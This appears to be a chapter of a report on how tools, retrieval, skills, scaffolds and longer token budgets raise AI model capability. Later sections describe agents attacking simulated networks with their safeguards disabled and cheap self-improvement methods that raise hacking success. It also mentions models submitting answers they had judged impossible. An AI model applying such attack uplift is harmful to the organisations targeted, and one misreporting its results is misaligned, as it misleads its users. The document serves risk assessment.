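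Fine-tuning a model in one domain can weaken its skills in others, which researchers call forgetting. This happens because a model uses many of the same weights for different skills. Fine-tuning on medicine, for example, adjusts those weights to reduce errors in medical text, even if the changes make the model worse at mathematics. People who modify a model can limit the damage by mixing examples of the older skills into the training data or by making smaller changes to the weights.

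Fine-tuning a model for one purpose can damage general abilities, such as following instructions and recovering from mistakes. Someone who wants the model only for that purpose may not care if it gets worse at everything else, but long tasks such as hacking depend on these abilities too. Li and colleagues found that, partway through training, one of the Feyospace models sometimes stopped after describing its next action, without taking it, or repeated a fragment of text until it ran out of space. These faults had largely disappeared by the end of training.

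Fine-tuning can also reduce the variety of a model's answers. Training that rewards successful attempts makes the model favour the approaches that have worked most often, and it may stop trying others that would occasionally solve a harder problem. In an invented example, a model solves each of ten problems 20% of the time, so its pass@1 is 0.2 and its pass@10, which allows ten attempts at each problem, is about 0.89. After fine-tuning, it always solves four of the problems and never solves the other six, so its pass@1 and pass@10 are both 0.4. The fine-tuned model is twice as likely to succeed for someone who can try only once, but the original is better for someone who can make ten attempts and reliably recognise success.

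## What do tools, retrieved documents and written instructions add?

Tools, retrieved documents and written instructions can improve a model's work without changing its weights, so they work with closed models and cause no forgetting. A search engine or patient database supplies information that the weights lack, while a calculator or simulation program supplies exact results. A tool that sends email, runs code or operates laboratory equipment lets the model change things in the outside world. Written instructions give the model a method to follow for a task.

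### How a model calls a tool

A language model only produces text, so the software around it has to run any tools. That software first puts each tool's name, purpose and required inputs in the model's context, all the text the model can read while it composes an answer. To use a tool, the model writes a request in a fixed format, and the software runs the tool and returns the output, as it did with Toolformer.

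The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* illustrates this with a weather tool that takes a location and, optionally, units. The model writes a request containing the tool's name, "San Francisco" and "imperial". The tool returns a line of text (68°F, partly cloudy, light winds), which the model can use in its reply.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, is now the most common standard for these exchanges. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) explains that before MCP, programmers had to write a separate adapter for every pairing of an AI application with a tool. Connecting 5 applications to 100 tools could take 500 adapters. With a shared standard, each application and each tool needs only one, or 105 in all. Anyone can publish an MCP server, a small program that offers one or more tools, and adding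 one to a coding agent can take a single command.

### Exact computation

In 2023, ChemCrow connected GPT-4 to 18 chemistry tools, and Coscientist combined a language model with web search, code execution and laboratory automation to plan and run experiments. *Crucible* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured what such tools add to recent models. It gave 14 open-weight models 1,078 chemistry tasks, with 75 specialist tools and a few general ones for running code and handling files.

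One kind of task is to find the energy difference between two shapes of the same molecule. For example, butane can be stretched out or kinked, and the stretched shape has slightly less energy. Without tools, a model has to recall the difference or estimate it from similar molecules. That may work for butane, which is in textbooks, but it is unreliable for a molecule that few people have studied.

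With tools, the model chooses a method of calculation and sends both shapes to a quantum chemistry program. The program might return, for example, energies of −158.4580 and −158.4566 hartrees, a standard unit in this field. The difference is 0.0014 hartrees, or about 0.9 kilocalories per mole. This is only about a hundred-thousandth of either total, so the energies have to be calculated rather than guessed.

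Tools raised every model's overall score by a factor of about two to three. The best model, GLM-5.3, rose from 0.239 out of 1 without tools to 0.545 with them. The weakest rose from 0.148 to 0.302, a smaller absolute gain. Some of the gain comes from ordinary Python code rather than specialist chemistry software, because the models without tools could run neither. Tasks that require running experiments or simulations, which is impossible without tools, account for less than a tenth of GLM-5.3's gain.

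Tools helped little where no program could supply the answer. At predicting how much product a reaction would yield, even the best model did no better than guessing the same figure every time. GLM-5.3 predicted a yield of 80% for a reaction that had yielded 0.5%. It had considered that an additive might disable the catalyst, but dismissed the idea as speculative.

Removing tools one group at a time gives a better idea of which ones matter. *ReTRACE* (2026) did this with an agent that plans how to make a molecule from ingredients that can be bought. Running on Claude Opus 4.8, the agent produced an acceptable first-choice plan for about 70% of 190 target molecules. Without a tool that predicts possible last steps from data on known reactions, this fell to 42%. Removing the tools that report a molecule's structure and properties made no statistically significant difference.

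In a medical test, *Ascent* (2026) withheld tools that turn questions about clinical data into database queries. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the queries itself and was about as accurate as with them, though it made 1.5 to 2.1 times as many tool calls. A specialist tool can also make performance worse. In *MADE* (2026), an agent searching for new materials did better without a program that estimated how promising each candidate was, perhaps because the estimates misled it. A tool seems to add most when it provides data or computing power that the model lacks, and little when it duplicates what a strong model can already do.

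### Knowledge the weights lack

Retrieval gives a model relevant documents to read when it answers a question. The software first splits the documents into passages, often a few hundred words long. A separate neural network, called an embedding model, turns each passage into a vector, which is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The same network turns the user's question into a vector, and the software compares the question's vector *q* with each passage's vector *d*:

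$$\text{similarity} = \frac{q \cdot d}{|q|\,|d|}$$

The similarity score is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. With vectors of only two numbers, a question at (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.96 with a passage at (0.6, 0.8) and 0 with one at (−0.6, 0.8). The software adds the highest-scoring passages to the model's context, along with the question. Many systems also look for matching words, since a vector search can miss an exact name or product code.

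Retrieval can give a model facts that it could not have learned in training because the documents containing them, such as patient records, were private or did not yet exist. *RadOnc-GPT* (2025) describes an agent, built on GPT-4o without fine-tuning, that fetches radiotherapy patients' records from hospital databases. The agent reproduced basic facts from the records without error and came close to experts in identifying late side effects and cancers that had returned.

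Tools can also extract information that a text model cannot get from a document. The review *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026) describes an AI agent for cancer care that gave GPT-4 access to medical databases, web search and image-analysis programs, including one that detects certain mutations from photographs of tissue. On 20 realistic cases, the agent made much more accurate decisions than GPT-4 alone. The test was small and did not separate the benefit of the image analysis from that of the searches.

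Retrieval can fail even when the right passage is in the collection. A passage about a drug's dose for children may closely resemble a question about the dose for adults, and an outdated guideline may score as highly as its replacement. Retrieving more passages makes it more likely that the right one is included, but also gives the model more irrelevant text to sort through. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) reports that showing models 100 retrieved items instead of 10 made it almost certain that something relevant was included, but accuracy fell by 10 to 16 percentage points and token use rose tenfold.

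### Written instructions

An agent can be given skills for tasks that require a method more than a fact. A skill is a folder of written instructions for a type of work, sometimes with ready-made scripts, templates or reference material. The agent sees a short description of each skill and opens the full instructions when they seem relevant. The typical instruction file is only about 1,200 tokens long. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted about two million skills in public collections, including some duplicates.

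One study tested skills on 87 tasks, using 18 combinations of model and scaffold. Each combination attempted each task three times with skills and three times without, and automatic tests checked the results. The skills contained general expertise, not answers to the tasks. On average, they raised the success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, with large differences between domains.

| Domain | Without skills | With skills | Gain in points | Number of tasks |
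|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 42.0% | 70.8% | 28.8 | 14 |
| Media and content production | 23.3% | 47.4% | 24.1 | 5 |
| Cybersecurity | 29.5% | 48.4% | 18.9 | 7 |
| Industrial and physical systems | 23.9% | 39.6% | 15.7 | 14 |
| Finance and economics | 19.1% | 33.3% | 14.2 | 9 |
| Office work | 40.5% | 53.0% | 12.6 | 14 |
| Software engineering | 37.6% | 49.2% | 11.6 | 16 |
| Mathematics and operations research | 45.7% | 55.4% | 9.7 | 8 |

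Li, Liu and colleagues think skills help most with specialised procedures that are rare in training data, and least in fields such as programming, which models already know well. However, the numbers of tasks are small, so a single task can have a large effect. On one network intrusion detection task, the success rate rose from zero to 81.5%, which accounts for more than half of the average gain in cybersecurity. The project also rejected proposed tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, so the averages probably overstate how much a good skill would help with an arbitrary task.

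Short, focused instructions worked much better than exhaustive ones, which added less than one percentage point to the success rate. Skills lowered the success rate on 13 of the 87 tasks, usually by a few points. In some of these cases, the instructions prescribed an unnecessarily elaborate procedure or replaced a better method that the agent would otherwise have used.

Agents could not produce the same benefit by writing their own skills. In the three combinations where Li, Liu and colleagues tried this, success rates were 8 to 12 points lower than for the same agents with no skills. Some of the instructions were wrong but confidently worded, and in other cases the agent never opened them. Useful skills therefore still depended on human expertise, but once an expert has written one, anyone can copy the file. Larger tests are appearing, such as *SkillForgeBench* (2026), which has 842 tasks,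 each based on a different skill, including 27 in security and privacy.

### Too many tools and wrong calls

Giving a model more tools can make it worse at using them. Each tool's description takes up space in the context. In an example from Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, the descriptions of 58 tools used about 55,000 tokens before the user had asked anything. The most common failures were choosing the wrong tool and filling in the wrong inputs, especially when tools had similar names.

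Li, Song and colleagues, mostly from Alibaba Cloud, found that models given more tools more often chose an unsuitable one or wrote a faulty request. The share of cases in which the model called no tool rose from 8% to 19%. Similarity between tools may matter more than their number. In *Beyond Static Tools* (2026), expanding a library of scientific tools from 100 to 500 did not consistently help and sometimes reduced accuracy. Near-duplicates, such as two heat calculators with slightly different assumptions, could prevent the model from choosing the right tool.

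One remedy is to let the model search for tools and load only the few it needs. In Anthropic's internal tests with large collections of tools, this raised Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 49% to 74% and the newer Opus 4.5's from 79.5% to 88.1%. But a search step can cause new errors. In a test with medical calculators, *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) required models to search for each tool and then call it through a separate command. One Qwen model kept trying to call the tools directly, and the software rejected such calls in 95 of 96 runs. The model eventually did as well as when it could see all the tools, but used three times as many tokens.

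Models can also choose the right tool and still get the answer wrong. In the same study, they were much better at selecting the right medical calculators than at producing correct values with them. In *Crucible*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro planned eight calculations to compare two shapes of a molecule, but the software rejected four of them for exceeding the computing limit. The model identified the remaining results as insufficient, but it estimated the missing value and submitted an answer twice as large as the correct one. Liu and colleagues also included seven design tasks that no molecule could satisfy. Models submitted a molecule in 90 of 98 attempts at these tasks, sometimes after concluding that the requirements were impossible.

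### The power to act

If a model can only look things up or calculate, a person has to act on the answer. Tools that run code, send messages or move money can let the model act itself, even if they don't add to its knowledge. They also change the consequences of a mistake, because a person can ignore a wrong answer but may be unable to reverse a payment.

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examined 177,436 publicly available tools from 19,388 MCP servers published between November 2024 and February 2026. Stein did the study for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks, and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sort the tools into those for reading information, for analysis and for taking action. Fourteen experts each checked 100 tools and agreed with the model's choice 81% of the time.

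Action tools made up 36% of the published tools, but their share of downloads rose from 27% to 65% over the 16 months. Much of the growth came from general-purpose tools, such as those that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer. Software development and other computing work accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of downloads. Payment tools were a much smaller group, but the number of servers able to make payments grew from 46 in January 2025 to more than 1,200 a year later, according to *How are AI Agents used?*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of the study.

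Outsiders sometimes add an ability before the original developer does. An unofficial server that connected agents to Google Calendar appeared in December 2024. Anthropic added its own calendar tool to Claude in April 2025, and OpenAI added one to ChatGPT that August. AI agents also increasingly help write such servers. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 6% of new servers in January 2025 and 62% in February 2026.

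These figures are better evidence of what developers are trying out than of how agents are used. A download shows that someone installed a server, but an agent may never have used it. Stein could match only 3,854 of the servers to download records. The data also omit private tools and many of the connectors built into commercial chatbots.

The supply of tools has probably kept growing. *Island flags security concerns in nearly half of MCP servers* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the security company Island scanned 33,563 server builds containing 475,865 tools in August 2026. This count and the earlier one used different methods, so they do not give a reliable growth rate. Island found that 36% of the builds matched at least one of its rules for prioritising security reviews, though a match does not mean that a server has an exploitable flaw.

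## How much do scaffolds and longer running time add?

A scaffold lets a model work on a task for hours instead of giving a single reply. Switching from one well-made scaffold to another usually changes success rates by only a few percentage points, though the same model has scored over 40 points higher in one scaffold than in another. Longer running time helps a great deal with hacking, where an agent can test its work as it goes, but hardly at all on at least one medical test.

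### The agent loop

A model that can call tools becomes an agent when a program keeps feeding the results back to it and prompting it for the next step. The simplest such program is a short loop:

```
record = the task
repeat:
    observe: put the instructions, tool descriptions and record into the context
    decide:  have the model choose an action
    act:     run the action and collect the result
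    record:  add the action and its result to the record
    check:   stop if the model has submitted an answer or the budget has run out
```

Suppose the task is to fix a program that prints the wrong date on 29 February. On the first pass, the model requests a search of the code for "February", and the scaffold runs the search and adds the matching lines to the record. On the next pass, the model reads those lines and opens a file. Later it edits a line, runs the program's tests and, when one fails, edits the line again. The model retains nothing between passes, so its only information about the job so far is what the scaffold gives it.

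The basic loop doesn't remind the model what remains to be done, so on a long job the model may repeat steps, skip some or stop early. With planning, the model writes and updates a list of steps, and the scaffold shows it the list on every pass. For *MedicalHarness*, Wang and colleagues built a scaffold whose parts they could switch off one at a time. When they removed the plan, the larger gpt-oss model stopped much sooner on tasks in a hospital's web applications. Its median run fell from about 177 passes to 63, and its success rate from 18% to about zero. A Qwen model did equally well on those tasks with or without a plan.

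Every pass also makes the record longer, and a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When the record no longer fits, memory features usually have the model summarise the older parts. Wang and colleagues set a limit of about 65,000 tokens and then switched the summaries off. The Qwen model's record overflowed in 67 of 72 runs on the web tasks, and its success rate fell from 44% to 5%. At the models' normal, larger limits, ordinary scaffolds summarised the record in only 2% to 5% of runs, so this feature matters mainly for long jobs.

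Some side tasks, such as reading fifty files to find one setting, fill the record with text that the main task does not need. A scaffold can pass such a task to a sub-agent, a fresh copy of the loop with its own empty record, and add only the sub-agent's short answer to the main record. Several sub-agents can also work at once. But a sub-agent may lack information that the main agent has, and none of the controlled studies described here measured how much sub-agents help.

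Finally, an agent may stop with a wrong answer or none, so a checker can examine the work before the loop ends. The checker can be a set of software tests, a second model or a simple rule that an answer must exist. In ZeroClaw, an open-source scaffold, a check on submissions raised the Qwen model's score on questions about long patient histories from 42% to 51%. On these questions and on medical calculations, missing answers explained much of the difference in scores between scaffolds. The share of runs that produced an answer differed by up to 54 percentage points, while scores on the questions that every scaffold answered usually differed by only 2 to 6 points.

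With all four additions, the loop looks like this:

```
plan = have the model list the steps                              (planning)
repeat:
    if the record is too long, summarise the older parts          (memory)
    put the instructions, tools, plan and record into the context
    have the model choose an action
    if it is a side task, start a fresh copy of the loop for it   (sub-agents)
    otherwise, run the action
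    add the result to the record and update the plan
    if the model has submitted an answer, test it:                (checker)
        stop if it passes; otherwise add the faults to the record
    stop if the budget has run out
```

### Dividing the credit between model and scaffold

An agent's score depends on both the model and the scaffold. To separate them, researchers run several models in several scaffolds and divide up the variation in the scores. In an invented example, a strong model scores 60% in one scaffold and 64% in another, while a weak model scores 30% and 38%. The average of all four scores is 48%. The models' own averages, 62% and 34%, are each 14 points away from it, and the scaffolds' averages, 45% and 51%, are each 3 points away. Adding the two effects predicts every score to within 1 point, and that last point belongs to the pairing of model and scaffold. The shares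 of the variance are in proportion to the squares of these numbers:

$$14^2 : 3^2 : 1^2 = 196 : 9 : 1$$

The model therefore accounts for 95% of the variance, the scaffold for 4% and the pairing for less than 1%.

Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, applied a more elaborate version of this method to public results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems in open-source Python programs. Most of the models had appeared in only one scaffold, so the effects of model and scaffold could not be separated. Bulut therefore concentrated on 35 runs in which 10 models and 10 scaffolds overlapped. In those runs, the model accounted for 81% of the variance in ability, the scaffold for 14% and the pairing for 5%. These estimates are imprecise because there were so few models and scaffolds. The interval for the model's share runs from 54% to 93%, and the scaffold's from 2% to 39%. On Terminal-Bench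 2.0, a set of command-line tasks with much more overlap between models and scaffolds, the corresponding shares were 88%, 8% and 4%, with narrower intervals.

A share of 14% can still be a considerable effect. Bulut measured ability on a logarithmic scale, on which the scaffolds in the SWE-bench group had a standard deviation of about 0.92. If a model solves a task half the time in an average scaffold, a scaffold one standard deviation better would raise its chance to about 72%, compared with about 91% for a model one standard deviation better.

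Wang and colleagues ran five open-weight models in five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks, three times each. The model accounted for 58% of the variance, the scaffold for 12%, the particular pairing of model and scaffold for another 12%, and differences between repeated runs for the remaining 18%.

Another study, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), found that the choice of scaffold had almost no effect. It tested three open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 programming tasks. The gap between a model's scores in its best and worst scaffolds was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. The scaffold accounted for 0.3% of the variance.

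But some gaps are very large. In *MedicalHarness*, the larger gpt-oss model scored 36% on the questions about patient histories when run in ZeroClaw and 80% in Claude Code. Bulut cites an audit of SWE-bench results that found differences of up to 30 points between scaffolds running the same model.

### Reconciling the studies

Much of the disagreement comes from dividing up different things. Dan and colleagues started with the variance in individual passes and failures, most of which has nothing to do with the choice of agent. The difficulty of the task accounted for about 32% of it, and unexplained variation from one attempt to the next for 65%. Model, scaffold and pairing together accounted for only 3.3%, and the model's part was 80% of that. Leaving out the run-to-run variation in the medical study as well gives a fairly consistent picture (rounding means that one row does not add up to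 100%):

| Test | Model | Scaffold | Pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| MedicalHarness | 71% | 15% | 15% |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | 80% | 9% | 11% |

The comparison is rough, since the studies used different scales and Bulut's figures for the pairing include some run-to-run noise.

The scaffold's share of the variance also depends on which models are compared. Suppose a model scoring 54% and 62% replaces the weak one in the invented example. Changing scaffold still shifts one model's score by 4 points and the other's by 8, but the scaffold's share of the variance rises from 4% to 64% because the two models are now so similar. Bulut's data included runs submitted between 2023 and 2026, when models improved greatly, which probably raised the model's share.

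The choice of tasks also affects how much a scaffold adds. The three models in the SWE-Bench Pro study solved between 84% and 98% of the problems, which left little room for a better scaffold to help. On the questions about patient histories too long for the model to read at once, the scaffold and its pairing with the model together accounted for 40% of the variance. A large effect is unsurprising there, because a scaffold largely determines which parts of a long record the model reads.

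Random variation between runs can also look like a scaffold effect. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three scaffolds and repeated many of the runs unchanged. On 45 of the hardest SWE-bench tasks, changing the scaffold altered the outcome of 13% of tasks in the median comparison. Running the same agent again also altered 13%, and changing the model altered 26%. Many published comparisons ran each combination only once, so a gap of a few points may be noise. The 44-point gap for gpt-oss is less likely to be noise, because it is an average over three runs and even the best scaffold's lead over the second-best was larger than chance would readily explain.

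Scores also depend on how well researchers have connected a scaffold to the test and on the scaffold's own limits. Liu and Han cite a study in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a complete one. In their own experiments with one Qwen model, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two scaffolds. This seems to be partly because the model's replies sometimes hit a length limit, and Claude Code then prompted the model to continue while OpenCode did not. Of the 34 runs that ended this way, 33 failed.

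OpenCode was not a worse scaffold in general, though. With the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it beat the scaffold mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hard tasks. Training is one possible cause of such effects. Liu and Han mention a study in which models fine-tuned on work recorded in one scaffold lost up to 29 points when run in another.

The choice of scaffold often affects cost more than success. Running GLM-5.3-Flash on the hard tasks cost three to four times as much in Claude Code as in OpenCode, but it solved no detectably greater number of tasks. Claude Code sends the model about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, while mini-SWE-agent sends about 800. But for some other models, the scaffolds' costs were within 10% of each other.

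Nearly all these comparisons were between complete scaffolds that share the same basic loop, so they measured the benefit of changing scaffolds. The shares in the table are weak evidence of how much a first scaffold adds, because without any loop a model cannot run a test, read the result and correct its work.

### Letting an agent run for longer

Researchers usually count test-time compute in tokens. The totals look large because the model rereads the whole record at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, an agent has processed about 10 million tokens by its 140th step, although the record is only 140,000 tokens long. Rereading is cheaper than reading new text because the developer's computers can store their earlier work. For two of the models that Liu and Han tested, the developers charged about 3% and 29% of the normal price for rereading.

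In *More compute, more capability*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that agents solved about 8% of the tasks in its hacking suite only when they had a token budget of at least 10 million. Some of those tasks took up to 50 million tokens. The suite has only about 70 tasks, so 8% is about six.

AISI also estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For the best models, the horizon rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task to 14 hours with 50 million. AISI notes elsewhere that the longest task in the suite takes a person 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure is an extrapolation. Another recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours.

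The smallest number of tokens that any agent needed for a task rose roughly in proportion to the time a person would need. If tokens were the only limit, a budget 20 times larger would have allowed tasks about 20 times longer. It allowed tasks six or seven times longer, which suggests that some of the longer tasks were too difficult for the models at any budget AISI tried.

The benefit varied widely outside hacking. In AISI's full paper on the subject, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models much larger budgets than testers normally allow. The agents could submit answers repeatedly, and the scaffold summarised the record whenever it passed 130,000 tokens.

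| Test | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Command-line tasks | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Programming | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
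| HealthBench Hard | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and the gains on the top two tests varied greatly between models. The usual budgets in programming were already large, so the small gains there do not mean that running time is unimportant. AISI found that increasing the budget tenfold from 1 million tokens improved results on the two software tests by about 25%. HealthBench's usual budget, by contrast, is tiny, but multiplying it by more than 600 made almost no difference.

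### Multi-step attacks

Results on cyber ranges, the simulated networks that OpenAI also used to test gpt-oss, depend heavily on running time because one attack can take dozens of steps. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on two of AISI's ranges. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. The person running the agent needed no technical skill to get this improvement and just had to pay for more tokens.

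Newer models made a larger difference. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o (August 2024) completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps in an attack on a company network, while Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed 9.8. The best run at any token budget reached step 22. On a seven-step attack against an industrial control system, the newest models averaged less than 1.5 steps.

Models have since completed both ranges. AISI estimated that the company attack, The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours, up from an earlier estimate of 14. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in April 2026. No model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and the other range in 3 of 10.

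AISI then built a harder range called Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The quickest of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. A real attack on a defended company would be harder, but the cost of running the model would not be much of an obstacle.

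### Why checkable tasks gain most

An agent that can check its work can use extra tokens to find and correct its mistakes. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the agent gets each one right 95% of the time. Without checks, it gets all 20 right about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). If it can always tell when a step has failed and can retry it once with the same chance of success, each step succeeds 99.75% of the time and the whole task about 95% of the time. The benefit of checking grows with the length of the task.

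Hacking and programming suit this approach because they give quick, clear feedback, such as whether a program crashes or a stolen password works. AISI expects smaller gains where feedback is missing, slow or unreliable.

McFadyen and colleagues used Humanity's Last Exam to test the effect of feedback. Further submissions raised the share of questions solved by about 25 percentage points when the software told the agent whether each answer was correct, and by about 9 when it only acknowledged each answer. Even the 9-point gain counts a question as solved if any of the submitted answers was right. Outside a test, nobody can tell an agent whether its answer to an open question is correct, so the 25-point gain applies only to work where answers can be checked reliably.

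HealthBench had no such check, and the models sometimes wrote a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. But when McFadyen and colleagues split the same budget among ten separate attempts and counted only the best one, the share of cases with an above-median answer rose from 50% to 78%. The extra computation had produced better answers, but identifying them required the test's marking scheme, which physicians wrote and an ordinary user would not have.

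Even with feedback, an agent can stop trying new approaches before it uses up its token budget. On SWE-Bench Pro, more than nine in ten unsuccessful runs ended because the model kept submitting nearly the same answer. A larger budget would have helped little in those runs unless something also led the model to try a different approach.

### Will better models make scaffolds unnecessary?

A common argument against worrying about scaffolds is that the next model will soon do as well without a clever one. Good evidence supports this for the strongest models on ordinary programming tasks. In Liu and Han's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of 45 hard SWE-bench tasks in Claude Code, a large commercial product. It solved 37 in mini-SWE-agent, which has a single tool and no way of shortening the record. Both scaffolds left several tasks unsolved, so there was some room for a difference to show.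 Liu and Han also tested Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code without the file-editing tools, without the command line, and in a version from a year earlier. None of these changes moved its results by more than one task.

Newer models also depend less on an older technique, making several separate attempts. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting a fixed budget among ten attempts helped recent models less than earlier ones. On FrontierMath, three of the newest models did worse with ten attempts than with one long run, even though one correct answer among the ten counted as a success.

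However, a newer model does not always depend less on its scaffold. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved between 19 and 23 of the 45 hard tasks in the three scaffolds that Liu and Han tried. Its replacement, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, solved 20 or 21 in mini-SWE-agent and 27 in OpenCode. Someone who had tested the new model on these tasks only in mini-SWE-agent would have concluded that it was no better than the old one. On 445 other SWE-bench tasks, most of them easier, scores in the two scaffolds differed by less than 2 points.

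The objection applies even less to running time. AISI found that newer models gain more from a large token budget than older ones. On its hacking tasks, time horizons rose about 60% faster across models released over the past year when the budget was 50 million tokens rather than 2.5 million. Runs this long need at least a simple scaffold that can summarise the record and carry on. As models improve, they may therefore gain less from elaborate scaffolds and more from a simple one with a large token budget.

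A scaffold or a larger budget can also make a task possible with a model that is already available, even if a future model will manage it in the simplest loop. People limited to small open-weight models by cost or hardware may also benefit from scaffolds for longer than users of the strongest commercial models. All five models in the medical study were small open-weight models, and the scaffold and its pairing with the model accounted for about a quarter of the variance there.

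## How far do modifications raise the ability to attack computers?

Researchers spent less than $36 on computing to raise an open-weight model's success rate on student hacking puzzles by more than 40%. In real attacks, criminals and spies have connected commercial models to ordinary hacking tools and used them against dozens of organisations at a time. It is much less clear how much of the damage came from adding those tools, because the models were already capable and nobody has compared the attacks with what the same people could have done without the tools.

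### Why hacking responds well to modification

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) argues that the quick, clear feedback in hacking also lets an agent improve itself. The agent can keep its successful attempts and learn from them without a teacher.

Attackers also have money to gain. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, earns criminals an estimated billion dollars or more a year. Many companies pay bounties to researchers who report flaws. With rewards this large, it can make sense to pay for many failed attempts.

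Attackers can often practise on a copy, too. Someone looking for a flaw in a commercial program can install it on a private machine, crash it, restore it and start again as often as they like. A live system may respond in ways the attacker cannot undo, such as locking an account after several wrong passwords, blocking the attacker's address or alerting the staff. Wei and colleagues call resettable targets "non-stateful" and live ones "stateful".

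Suppose an agent's attack works on 10% of attempts, and each attempt is independent. Thirty attempts on a private copy give a 96% chance of at least one success. On a live system that shuts the attacker out after three failures, the chance is only 27%. An attacker can improve those odds by using the computing budget beforehand on fine-tuning, a better scaffold or rehearsals. Alternatively, the attacker can target more systems. One attempt on each of a thousand live systems would produce about a hundred successes, even if no system allowed a second try.

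### The Princeton experiment

Wei and colleagues, most of them at Princeton, tested how far an attacker could improve an agent with 8 GPU-hours of computing, equivalent to running one advanced AI chip for eight hours. The agent was Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight programming model with 32 billion parameters, running in an existing scaffold for capture-the-flag challenges. They assumed the attacker had no stronger model, web access or expert advice, so any improvement had to come from the agent's own attempts.

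The main test had 36 puzzles from a competition for high-school students, with another 54 set aside for practice. The unmodified agent, allowed up to 20 rounds of commands per attempt, solved 58% of the test puzzles on the first attempt. The researchers then tried five modifications. The table gives the average number of the 36 puzzles that remained unsolved.

| Modification | Attempts per puzzle | Unsolved before | Unsolved after |
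|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the attempt from scratch | Up to 10 | 15.1 | 7.0 |
| Rewriting the prompt after each failure | Up to 10 | 16.2 | 6.7 |
| Allowing 30 rounds instead of 20 | 1 | 16.2 | 15.1 |
| Fine-tuning on 33 successful records | 1 | 16.2 | 16.8 |
| Redesigning the scaffold's workflow twice | 1 | 16.2 | 13.2 |

The starting figures differ slightly because the researchers estimated the effect of repetition by resampling a set of runs.

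Rewriting the prompt gave the best result for the compute used. After each failure, the model read the record of its attempt and added advice to the prompt about what to stop doing and what to try next. Within the 8 GPU-hours, this raised the score by more than 40%, from 0.58 to above 0.81, eliminating over half of the failures. Wei and colleagues concluded that it posed the highest risk of the five methods. But after ten attempts, it led simple repetition by only 0.3 puzzles. Repetition also uses less compute per attempt, so the same compute budget allows up to 33 plain attempts but at most 15 with rewriting.

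Both methods depend on being able to try again, so the gain of more than 40% applies only to targets that an attacker can reset. The other three can help with a single attempt on a live system, but their effects were smaller. Raising the limit on rounds beyond about 40 brought no further improvement. In one run with a limit of 60 rounds, the agent repeated the same output from the fifth round until the end.

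For the workflow redesign, the model wrote new versions of the program that controls its steps, and the researchers tested each version on the practice puzzles. After two redesigns, the agent solved about 15% more of the test puzzles at the first attempt. It stopped writing commands in a format the scaffold couldn't read, an error that had caused nearly three failures per run. A version from the ninth redesign did no better than the one from the second. Each redesign took about 2 GPU-hours, so the compute budget would allow only about three.

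Self-training gave mixed results. The agent worked through the practice puzzles once, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the 33 records of its successful attempts. They reported that five passes through these records made the model consistently better on the test puzzles, but their separate count of failures shows no improvement at the first attempt. After ten passes, the model was also twice as likely to get stuck repeating one response, an example of the loss of variety that fine-tuning can cause. The process took 7.1 of the 8 GPU-hours, so an attacker with the same computing time would probably gain more from repeated attempts or a better scaffold.

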